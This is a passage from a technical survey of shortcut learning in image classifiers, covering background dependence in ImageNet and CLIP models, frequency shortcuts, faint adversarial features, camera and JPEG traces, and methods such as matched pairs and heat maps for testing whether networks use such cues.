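People tend to centre the subject of a photograph and make it large. Fatima and colleagues found that most objects in ImageNet are near the centre and that they fill about half the picture on average. A network could more often name a category from the background alone if its objects were smaller and less central, though the correlation was weak.

To vary size and position directly, they cropped each object to its bounding box, shrank it to one of three sizes, and pasted it at the centre or in the top right corner of a 224-by-224-pixel scene. The scene was either the object's own background, with the object painted out, or a random one. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, which scores 85.9% on the unaltered photographs.

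| Object's size (share of picture) | Own scene, centre | Own scene, corner | Random scene, centre | Random scene, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels (25%) | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 84 pixels (14%) | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 56 pixels (6%) | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

Placing a central object in a random scene lowered the score by 12 points at the largest object size and 39 at the smallest. Position mattered much less. The pasted rectangles include a little of the original surroundings, so the effect of the background may be larger than measured.

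Some scenes lowered accuracy much more than random ones did. Fatima and colleagues took ten categories, nearly all dog breeds, that networks recognise mainly by the animal. They pasted these animals into scenes that trigger a label of their own, such as "snorkel", "gondola" or "volleyball". With the animal at its largest and in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy fell from 79.8% on the original scenes to 17.0% on the new ones. The original scenes help little with these categories, so the network must have recognised most of the animals from the pasted rectangle. In the new scenes, the background outweighed the animal.

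Stronger augmentation raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%, but lowered it from 46.6% to 36.4% on the largest objects placed in the corner of a random scene. Fatima and colleagues suggest that augmentation may draw attention to the background. Another possible explanation is that the training recipe included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and divides the label between the two by area. This teaches the network to give a small rectangle in a larger scene only a small share of the label, and the test pictures have the same layout.

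### Captions and larger models

CLIP learned from captioned web images, which show objects in many more settings than ImageNet's images do. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether CLIP models still depend on backgrounds. Its test set, CounterAnimal, divides wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal into 7,174 with an "easy" background and 5,926 with a "hard" one. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

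The table gives results for four larger CLIP models. LAION-2B contains roughly two billion captioned images, and DataComp-1B contains roughly one billion that were more carefully filtered. The last column shows the error rate on hard backgrounds divided by the error rate on easy ones.

| CLIP model | Training images | Easy | Hard | Difference | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 1.7 |
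| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better data reduce the dependence on backgrounds, while more data of the same quality does little. This holds when dependence is measured by the difference in accuracy, but the error ratio did not improve. The better models make fewer mistakes regardless of background, and a hard background still nearly doubles their number of mistakes.

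They also found that networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on the hard photographs than CLIP did. But they had used a CLIP model to choose the backgrounds, keeping those where its accuracy differed most, so the test concentrates on CLIP's weaknesses and doesn't show that ImageNet training is safer. Older tests, as they point out, were built around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks, which probably favoured CLIP.

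*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that even a large drop in accuracy on this same test set need not come from the background. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded, and this change of pose could cause errors by itself. The paper also shows a case where the surroundings did cause the error, with CLIP ViT-B/16 predicting "water ouzel" because of the water. It introduces a set of controlled variants to test 18 CLIP models.

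Spurious ImageNet allows a fairly close comparison of captions with ordinary labels. Its score, averaged over 100 cues, is the chance that a network gives a class such as "hummingbird" a higher probability for a random picture of that class than for a random picture of the cue alone. A ConvNeXt-L trained only on the usual 1,000 categories scored 0.803. It scored 0.879 when first trained with CLIP on the captioned images of LAION-2B, and 0.910 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with separate categories for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Captions helped, but learning the accompanying objects as separate categories seems to have helped more.

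*From What to How* (2025) tested several CLIP vision transformers on 50 of these cues and on others that its own method found. The cues affected CLIP less than they affected linear classifiers, and they affected larger versions of CLIP even less. CLIP did worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with text in the image.

Multimodal models that answer in sentences often use a CLIP-style network to process the image, so they could inherit its shortcuts. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model of this kind, with SigLIP on ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated pictures that includes objects on unlikely backgrounds. LLaVA-1.5 classified 73.3% of the pictures correctly, and SigLIP classified 78.5% correctly when other software first cut out the objects and passed on only the relevant one. One of the rules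 they tried for choosing the relevant object uses the correct label, so 78.5% may be more than a deployed system could reach.

The broadest test is more recent. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured what happens as object and background become gradually less related. They painted the objects out of 1,137 ImageNet photographs and pasted in objects from 918 categories. To rank how far a category is from the scene's original one, they used the final layer of a trained classifier, which has a list of weights u for each category:

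d(i, j) = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| |u_j|)

The distance between two categories is small when a network uses similar features for both, and it was averaged over ten networks. All 35 models tested, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew, losing between 9 and 19 points from the closest pairs to the farthest. The size and position of the pasted object did not explain the decline.

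The decline in accuracy also appeared with distances based on networks such as DINOv2, but distances based on words gave quite different curves. The result therefore concerns scenes that suggest visually different categories, which are not always the scenes a person would find strange. For a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with people or man-made things, accuracy rose with distance.

Caption training and scale have reduced background errors but not eliminated them. This is well established for CLIP-style models, but the LLaVA-1.5 score is only weak evidence about later, larger multimodal models.

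### Missing an object and reporting an absent one

A network that depends on context can make two different mistakes. If it answers "hummingbird" only when it detects both the bird and a feeder, it would miss a hummingbird in a car park but would not report one at an empty feeder. If it gives that answer when it detects either, it would find the bird in the car park but would also report one at the empty feeder. Tests that change the background reveal the first mistake, and Spurious ImageNet reveals the second. Real networks add up evidence from both cues and can make both mistakes, even in one picture. Neuhaus and colleagues show bees on a feeder that networks labelled "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet category.

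Bersch and colleagues studied how ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, misses objects. The network combines information from all of an image's patches into one summary, which determines the label. They applied the final classifier to each patch separately to see which label it supported. In some errors, many patches supported the right object but the summary did not. The right label was still among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes swapped the top two labels corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, though they had tuned the rule on the same images. However, in most of the extra errors on distant backgrounds, few patches supported the object.

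False reports occur partly because a standard ImageNet classifier has to choose one of 1,000 labels, and none of them means "empty feeder" or "nothing here". Beery and colleagues trained a second version of their network with a label for empty pictures, and its overall error rates hardly changed (20.8% at familiar cameras and 41.1% at new ones). Still, such a label makes a correct answer possible for empty pictures. It also lets an ecologist count missed animals and false reports separately, which matters because missed animals make a population look too small and false reports make it look too large.

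### When context is good evidence

Context usually helps. When Bersch and colleagues put objects on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs, though some of that loss may come from the cutting out. Probability theory shows how much weight the setting deserves. If an animal looks the same wherever it stands, then

odds of the category = odds given the setting × how much better the category explains the animal's appearance

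If 1 in 50 bears photographed on grass is a polar bear and the rest are brown bears, the setting gives odds of 1 to 49 for a polar bear. In a clear photograph, the animal's appearance might be 1,000 times as likely for a polar bear as for a brown bear, which raises the odds to 1,000 to 49, a probability of 95%. In a blurred photograph, it might be only 5 times as likely, so the probability is 9% and "brown bear" is the sensible answer. The dogs in the snorkelling and volleyball scenes were clear enough to recognise, so the network gave the setting too much weight in those scenes.

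The odds must also match the place where people use the classifier. In a zoo where half the bears on grass are polar bears, the same blurred photograph has an 83% probability of showing a polar bear, and a classifier using the old odds would get it wrong. This problem is extreme for camera traps, because each camera films its own mix of species.

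## Cues that people cannot see: frequency patterns and camera traces

Networks can use visible cues, like a bird feeder or a patch of snow, but they can also use cues that a person would miss, such as a faint pattern spread over the whole picture or the marks that a camera and its software leave in the pixels. Because these cues have no outline, researchers can't isolate them by cutting out objects and pasting them elsewhere. Researchers find some of them by splitting pictures into spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness changes from place to place.

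### A picture as a sum of waves

Take a row of four pixels with brightness values of 9, 5, 7 and 3. It is the sum of three simpler rows.

| Part | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Slow wave (one cycle) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fast wave (two cycles) | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Sum | 9 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

Without the fast wave, the row becomes 7, 7, 5, 5, which is blurred into a bright half and a darker half. Without the slow wave, it becomes 8, 4, 8, 4, which keeps the fine stripes but loses the difference between the halves. A calculation called the Fourier transform splits a whole picture into waves in the same way, except that these waves run in different directions. In a photograph of a zebra, low frequencies carry the contrast between bright sky and dark ground, and higher ones carry the stripes. Each wave crosses the entire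 picture, so highlighting a region cannot show that a network depends on a particular wave.

### Frequencies that are enough to name a class

Networks that predict a continuous quantity, such as the height of a curve, tend to learn low frequencies first. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), tested whether classifiers do the same. They made four sets of artificial images, each with four classes, and trained ResNet-18 on them. In every set, one class contained waves from only one frequency band. The network always learned this class first, even when the band was the highest. A frequency cue was therefore easy to learn when it clearly set a class apart, whether the frequency was low or high.

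For real photographs, they used ten ImageNet categories. They removed one frequency at a time from a category's pictures and recorded how much the network's loss rose. For each category, they kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most and rebuilt all the test pictures from those alone. They called these frequencies a shortcut if the network still recognised the category and also gave its label to many filtered pictures of other things.

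| Network | Category | Recognised in original pictures | Recognised after filtering | Other filtered pictures given this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 | Golden retriever | 90% | 2% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-18, trained with stylised pictures | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |
| ResNet-50 | Airliner | 90% | 54% | 22% |

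Larger networks and stronger augmentation changed which categories had shortcuts but did not reliably remove them. For example, ResNet-50 recognised only 16% of the filtered zebras but had a shortcut for airliners that ResNet-18 lacked. Training with stylised pictures, which should make a network rely more on shape, produced the strongest shortcut in the table.

These results show that a few frequencies can be enough to produce a label, but not how much the network depends on them in an intact photograph. Filtering also makes every picture look strange, and a network may give strange pictures some default label, which could explain why one network labelled more than half of the other filtered pictures "Siamese cat". Wang and colleagues also give a single, more direct example, in which a network labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with 99.8% confidence. When they blended that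 picture with a photograph of a horse, the network was still 97.3% confident in "zebra" when the blend was 60% horse.

Frequency shortcuts are sometimes visible to people. The zebra's frequencies, for example, correspond largely to its stripes, which are part of what makes an animal a zebra but are not enough alone.

### Searching all of ImageNet

Testing frequencies one at a time is slow, and it can miss frequencies that help only in combination. Testing all 1,000 ImageNet categories this way would take 354 days on a single graphics processor, by one estimate. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, cut this to about nine days by testing groups of frequencies.

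Their search starts with large blocks of neighbouring frequencies. It draws 500 random selections, each containing 60% of the blocks, and rebuilds the pictures from each selection. For every category, it keeps the selections that give the lowest loss. It then divides the blocks in those selections into smaller ones and again draws 60%. After six stages, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

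The table shows how many of the 1,000 categories a network could still recognise from this small remainder. CCT is a compact transformer that includes convolutional layers.

| Network | More than 10% of pictures recognised | More than 50% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 categories | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

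Strong frequency shortcuts are therefore uncommon, though the random search may have missed some. One of the strongest was for "window screen", where ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the original pictures but 94% of the filtered ones. A window screen is a fine grid, so its texture is arguably a conceptual feature, like honeycomb's, and the filter may have helped just by removing distracting objects.

Categories with frequency shortcuts did better than the others on new photographs, on the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C, and even under small adversarial changes to the pixels. They did worse on the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R, where the usual textures are missing or different. So the same frequencies can be a stable cue under noise and a shortcut when the style changes. CCT, which had the most categories with frequency shortcuts, scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C compared with 48.9% for ResNet-50,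 although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. This is evidence against treating every such cue as a defect, but it doesn't show that frequency shortcuts made CCT robust, because the two networks differ in other ways.

### Predictive patterns too faint to see

An adversarial example is a picture with small, deliberate changes that make a network mislabel it, even though it looks unchanged to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had previously explained the errors as oversensitivity to noise.

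A calculation shows how an invisible pattern could be so predictive. Suppose pictures of one class contain a chequered pattern with a strength of one brightness level out of 255, and pictures of the other class contain its negative. Ordinary variation between pixels, perhaps with a spread of 50 levels, hides the pattern from people. But a network can multiply each pixel by +1 or −1 to match the pattern and average the results over 10,000 pixels. If the pixels vary independently, the spread of this average is only 50/√10,000 = 0.5 levels, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. Changing every pixel by two levels to reverse the pattern makes the network wrong about 98% of the time.

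Ilyas and colleagues define such patterns formally. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be a feature of picture x, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The feature is useful if

E[y f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all pictures. It is robustly useful if it still points the right way after the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min_δ y f(x + δ)] > 0

In the example, the first average is 0.89. The worst change of up to two levels per pixel turns it into −0.89, so the pattern is useful but not robust.

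To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues took pictures from CIFAR-10 and chose a new label for each at random. If a picture of a dog was assigned "cat", for example, they changed its pixels slightly until a trained network answered "cat", and stored it under that label. To a person, almost all the resulting pictures looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on them did well on ordinary test pictures with correct labels. The tiny changes must have carried information about real cats, because the visible content did not help the new network recognise cats.

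Ilyas and colleagues also altered unrelated pictures until each one's internal features in a standard network matched those of a training picture, then gave each altered picture the matching training picture's label. A network trained on the altered pictures scored 82.3% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). When Ilyas and colleagues instead matched the features of a network trained to resist hostile changes, the new network scored 85.4% and was also harder to fool.

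Shortcuts are therefore different from noise. A network that overfits to noise fails the ordinary test, but one that uses these faint patterns can pass it. A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily a shortcut, either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates faint patterns tied to meaningful, visible features from those that are independent artefacts of the dataset. The fine grain of an animal's fur could be a conceptual feature even if people can't see it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss such patterns because human vision isn't acute enough, or because people can't take in fine detail spread across a whole picture.

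Li and colleagues doubt that the faint patterns are real features, because these patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways. The methods they tried included matching different versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches and removing added noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy from the altered pictures by the accuracy from ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.79 for the robust patterns and 0.31 for the faint ones.

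This shows that the faint patterns are partly specific to networks trained with labels, which Li and colleagues also used to extract them. The patterns could still predict the label. Preserving a pattern one brightness level strong does little to help a network learn to fill in hidden patches. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples exploit no predictive pattern.

### Traces of cameras and files

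Dataset artefacts of this kind can come from how a photograph was taken and stored. The lens, sensor and camera settings all affect the pixels, as do later sharpening, resizing and JPEG compression. The faint signs they leave are called metadata traces because they correspond to facts that a file's metadata may record, such as the camera model.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for these traces in the internal features of 47 trained networks. They re-saved ImageNet photographs with six JPEG settings, combining three levels of quality with two ways of storing colour, and trained a linear probe to identify the setting from each network's features. For some vision-language models the probe was right more than 80% of the time, compared with one time in six for guessing. Vision-language models generally retained the most information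 about processing, while networks trained without labels or captions, such as DINOv2, retained the least.

Cameras were harder to identify. Ramos and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr and trained probes to identify which of nine manufacturers made the camera. People photograph birds and kitchens with different equipment, so a probe could use the subject to predict the manufacturer. To limit this, the researchers masked the central 95% of each picture and used different photographers for training and testing. The probes were still right more than 20% of the time for every vision-language model, and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing.

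### When a trace changes the answer

A network can retain a trace without using it, so Ramos and colleagues also tested whether traces affect classification. They labelled each test picture by a vote of the ten training pictures with the most similar features. In a favourable test, training pictures of the right category had the same JPEG setting as the test picture, and all others had a different one. In an unfavourable test, training pictures of the wrong categories shared the test picture's setting.

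Suppose that a test photograph of a duck has a similarity of 0.70 to a training photograph of another duck and 0.66 to one of a hen, and that sharing a JPEG setting adds 0.05 to the similarity. In the favourable test, the test photograph shares its setting with the other duck, so the duck scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.66. In the unfavourable test, it shares its setting with the hen, so the hen scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.70. If all the training photographs have one setting and the test photograph has another, the scores stay at 0.70 for the duck and 0.66 for the hen, so the duck scores higher.

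The real results followed this pattern. JPEG settings had the largest effect, especially on vision-language models, followed by sharpening and resizing. When all the training pictures shared one setting and the test picture had another, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. A standard robustness test, which damages all the test pictures in the same way, could therefore miss the problem. The favourable and unfavourable tests are extreme because each test picture needs its own specially processed training set. A weaker version of the same situation could occur if the pictures of one category came mostly from one website.

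To test the effect of cameras, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each network had to find the matching photograph from the other camera among a set of other pictures. All the networks did worse when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One network's accuracy fell from almost perfect to below 85%. Invisible traces probably do not explain the whole result, because photographs from a recent phone and a camera from 2004 can differ visibly in colour and sharpness.

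### Where the sensitivity comes from

Ramos and colleagues suspected that vision-language models retain these traces because their training uses little augmentation. They trained a CLIP model with and without random colour changes, greyscale and blur. Augmentation greatly reduced the information about file processing and its effect on classification, but reduced camera information less consistently. It is only part of the explanation, because SigLIP models are trained without heavy augmentation and still retain less information about JPEG settings than some other vision-language models.

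In *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), Stojnić and colleagues trace the sensitivity to links between metadata and labels in the training data. They measured these links with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (N(k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the observed combinations of JPEG setting and category differ from those expected if the two were independent, N is the number of pictures, and k is the smaller of the number of settings and the number of categories. V is 0 for no link and 1 for a perfect link. V was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21k, and networks trained on ImageNet-21k were also more sensitive to the traces.

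That comparison is weak evidence because the two collections differ in many other ways and both values are very small. With 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million pictures, chance alone would give ImageNet-1k a V of nearly 0.03.

A controlled experiment gives much better evidence. The researchers defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet category. They saved each training picture with its category's setting with probability p, and otherwise with a random one, and trained a separate ResNet-50 for each value of p. Because about 45 categories share each setting, even a perfect link between setting and category would only narrow the possible answers from 1,000 to about 45.

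As p increased, the probes identified JPEG settings more accurately and the settings interfered more with classification. Classification accuracy rose on test pictures saved with the same links as the training pictures, but fell on the original test pictures once the link was strong. Anyone who tested only on the matched pictures would have concluded that the network was improving.

The networks also became better at encoding resizing, the camera's maker and its aperture, although the researchers had changed only JPEG settings. Training a network to use one faint trace therefore seems to make it more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general. In ordinary training, the middle layers of ResNet-50 contained a lot of information about JPEG settings, and the later layers discarded some of it but kept it when the link was strong.

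Stojnić and colleagues used about 40 million captioned images from LAION that still had camera information. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than those of plots of land. They then built three sets of 6.4 million pictures each, with a V of 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396 between topic and camera settings, and trained CLIP-style networks on them. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, and the strongest link produced the most interference from camera type. The probe results were less clear. To create the strongest link, the researchers kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera settings, which also changed the mix of pictures and may have affected accuracy.

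### Removing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. The first added random blur, colour changes and greyscale during training. The second kept the trained network unchanged and added a linear layer after it, which computes weighted sums of the network's features.

They trained this layer by alternating between two steps, ten times each. First, they trained a classifier to identify the JPEG setting from the transformed features. Then they adjusted the layer to make the classifier's guesses as uncertain as possible, move features with the same setting apart, and keep all features close to their original values.

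In the table, "distraction" is the difference, in percentage points, between the favourable and unfavourable tests. A probe that guessed at random would be right 16.7% of the time for JPEG settings, 33.3% for resizing and 11.1% for the camera's maker.

| Remedy | JPEG probe | Resizing probe | Maker probe | JPEG distraction | Camera distraction | Accuracy on categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
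| None | 37.3% | 63.4% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 53.1% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Linear layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

Together, the remedies nearly eliminated the distraction from JPEG settings, although the probes could still detect the traces. The linear layer also weakened traces of resizing and camera type, which it had not been trained to remove. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points with both remedies, though Stojnić and colleagues describe it as preserved. That loss may not be worthwhile for a ResNet-50 whose JPEG distraction was initially only 2.7 points, unless its input files will come from very different sources.

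The remedies sometimes helped with unfamiliar pictures. Augmentation raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Part of this improvement probably has nothing to do with metadata, since varying colours in training also makes a network rely less on colour. The linear layer provides cleaner evidence because the network never receives altered colours. The layer helped the models most sensitive to metadata the most, but sometimes made less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2, worse.

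### Why re-saving the files may not be enough

Saving every picture again at one JPEG quality would give all the files the same final setting, but many could still contain traces of earlier settings. When software saves a JPEG file, it divides the picture into small blocks and rounds the strength of each wave in a block to a multiple of some step. Lower quality means larger steps.

Suppose software rounds a wave's strength to a multiple of 5 when it first saves a file, and to a multiple of 3 when it saves the file again. The values 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 become 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30. A file saved only once, with steps of 3, could also contain 3, 12, 18 and 27. If those values are missing throughout the file, there was an earlier save. This example assumes that the blocks line up and ignores small rounding errors in the pixels, but it shows how traces of an older setting can survive.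 Re-saving also can't restore colour detail that an earlier save discarded. A very coarse final save would hide more of the history, but it would destroy detail in the picture. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that they applied their own JPEG settings on top of whatever processing the photographs already had.

Stojnić and colleagues nearly tested the single-quality approach by training a network on Stable Diffusion pictures, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. A probe on this network still identified JPEG settings 29.9% of the time and resizing 61.6% of the time, similar to the rates for a network trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator had copied traces from its training pictures. Alternatively, a network trained on files of a single quality may never learn to ignore differences in quality.

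Random settings may therefore work better than a fixed one. In the controlled experiment with 22 settings, the network trained with no link between setting and category (p = 0) saw every setting in every category, and probes on its features identified JPEG settings at close to chance level. But the probes tested only for the new settings, so the features could still have contained older traces.

### Detecting generated images

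Sensitivity to faint traces can help distinguish generated images from photographs. Some detectors compare a picture's CLIP features with those of known real and generated images. Ramos and colleagues suggested that these detectors work because CLIP's features preserve fine pixel patterns that more robust networks discard, which would also explain why the features reveal JPEG settings and cameras.

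Stojnić and colleagues tested this idea with their ResNet-50 networks. They labelled each picture "real" or "generated" according to its nearest neighbour. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet was right 57.3% of the time on average, only a little better than guessing. Networks trained with strong JPEG links did better, although they were not trained to detect generated images. Removing metadata traces could therefore make a network better at classifying unfamiliar photographs but worse at detecting generated images.

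Detectors of generated pictures can also learn shortcuts. If the real pictures in a collection are JPEG files and the generated ones are not, a detector can score well by recognising JPEG compression. Ramos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Patrick Grommelt and colleagues, who found that such differences can make test results misleading. A detector that relied on compression could mistake a generated picture saved as a JPEG for a real one.

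## Separating the two kinds of feature in tests and in training

To test whether a detector of generated images only recognises JPEG compression, a researcher can save every picture both as a JPEG and in another format and check whether the detector's answers change. The same method works for any shortcut that the researcher can alter. The researcher changes one cue, keeps everything else the same, and compares the classifier's answers to the two versions, which form a matched pair.

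### Matched pairs

Suppose 200 bird photographs each exist in two versions, one with a usual background and one with an unusual background. The table shows how many an imaginary classifier labels correctly.

| | Right on the unusual background | Wrong on the unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the usual background | 150 | 30 |
| Wrong on the usual background | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The pairs also show that changing the background turned 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Two separate sets of photographs could give the same accuracies, but then something other than the background might explain the drop. The vultures, for example, spread their wings in the sky and fold them in trees.

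It also helps to test on a third version of the pictures, without the shortcut. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021), 30% of the training pictures had a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. Each test picture appeared in three versions, with the right line, the other class's line, or no line. A network that does well with the right line and badly with the wrong one is using the line, and its accuracy on the pictures without a line shows whether it has learned anything about the object. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) used a similar test on chest X-rays. In one test set, every X-ray that showed a given condition was stamped with that condition's symbol, and in the other, every X-ray that did not show the condition was stamped with it.

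Editing a picture can itself change the classifier's answer, so a test also needs a control edit, which makes the same kind of change without altering the cue. If the test replaces a lake with a forest, the control can replace the lake with another lake. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested a program that searches for shortcuts by editing pictures and measuring how much the network's class scores change. The program wrongly reported 10 of 30 proper control edits as shortcuts when it compared them only with small pixel changes, and none when it compared them with other proper controls.

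Changing one cue at a time can also miss a shortcut if several cues point to the same label. Suppose the object and eight shortcuts each add 1 to the score for "cat", and the network answers "cat" whenever the total is above zero. Reversing one shortcut lowers the total from 9 to 7, so the answer stays the same. Alavi found this effect in networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs with eight added shortcuts. A test that counted changed labels found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, but one that measured changes in the class scores found all eight.

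### Conflict, suppression and replacement

Researchers can alter a cue in three main ways, and each can lead to a false conclusion. A conflict test makes two cues point to different classes and records which one the network follows. A network can follow one cue in this test and still use the other. For example, the best rule for the cows and camels followed the background whenever the two cues disagreed, but still used the animal's shape to set its probabilities. The test's result also depends on how strong the tester made each cue, as Kim and colleagues showed with the keyboard hidden under elephant skin.

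A suppression test weakens or removes a cue and measures how much accuracy drops. If accuracy barely drops, the network may still use that cue in ordinary pictures but rely on another when it is suppressed. If accuracy does drop, the cause may be that the alteration makes the picture look strange. For example, shuffling pieces of a picture adds lines where the pieces meet.

Replacement swaps the cue for another normal value, such as a different real background, so the picture looks less strange. It is risky to assume that the edit worked. Alavi used image-generating software to replace backgrounds and another program to check the results. The edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14–43% of those that passed the check changed the type of background. If a network gives the same answer after a failed edit, that does not show whether it uses backgrounds.

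Park and colleagues ran several of these tests on linear probes they trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with added textures. The table shows results averaged over seven kinds of fixed features, for three training sets that differed in how often the texture matched the label.

| Texture matched the label in training | Accuracy, matching texture | Accuracy, conflicting texture | Labelled by conflicting texture | Accuracy, texture removed | Labelled by texture, object mostly removed |
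|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% | 83.7% |

Accuracy on the ordinary test, where textures match the objects, rises down the table while object recognition gets worse. The middle row shows why one kind of test is not enough. With the texture removed, these classifiers were almost as accurate as those in the top row, so they had learned to recognise the objects. Yet when the texture did not match the object, they gave the texture's label in 29.3% of cases.

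### Information that a network contains but does not use

All three rows of that table used the same fixed features and differed only in their probes. The features contained information about both object and texture, and the probe's weights determined which one affected the label. A linear probe therefore shows what information a later layer could use, but the network's own last layer may not use it.

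For example, suppose a network has one feature that responds to the bird, b, and another that responds to water, w. Its last layer computes

score for "waterbird" = 3b + 0w

A probe can detect water perfectly by reading w, but replacing the water with grass does not change the label, because w has a weight of zero. *Invisible Shortcuts* therefore measures separately how well a probe can identify JPEG settings and how much those settings interfere with classification. A failed linear probe is also inconclusive, because it can find only information it can read as a weighted sum. To test whether a network uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue in the picture or in the features and see whether the network's answer changes.

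### What heat maps can miss

Heat maps are a popular way to look for shortcuts without editing pictures. A heat map colours the regions of a picture that contributed most to a label. One way to find these regions is to calculate how much a small change to each pixel would change the class score.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of explanation on networks they had deliberately trained to depend on particular shortcuts: heat maps, measures of how strongly a network responds to a named concept, and lists of the training pictures with the most influence on an answer. All three were ineffective when the user did not know which shortcut to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A blur has no outline, so a map that highlights a bird's edge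 could mean the network uses the bird's shape or the contrast between a sharp bird and a soft background. Heat maps also sometimes indicated a shortcut that the network did not use.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models that learned a shortcut with explanations from models that did not. This is useful for evaluating the methods, but someone who has only one network and doesn't know what its shortcut might be has no shortcut-free model to compare it with.

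A heat map is more useful when the cue is visible and confined to one place. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters, and heat maps showed a ResNet-50 focusing on it. To test whether the watermark changed the network's answers, they compared its results on all of ImageNet's validation pictures with and without a similar watermark. Adding the watermark lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% and raised the average probability for "carton" from 0.07% to about 7.6%.

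### Worst-group accuracy

Making matched pairs requires editing pictures. If a collection already includes exceptions to the shortcut, researchers can instead divide it into groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut value, such as waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy in any of these groups.

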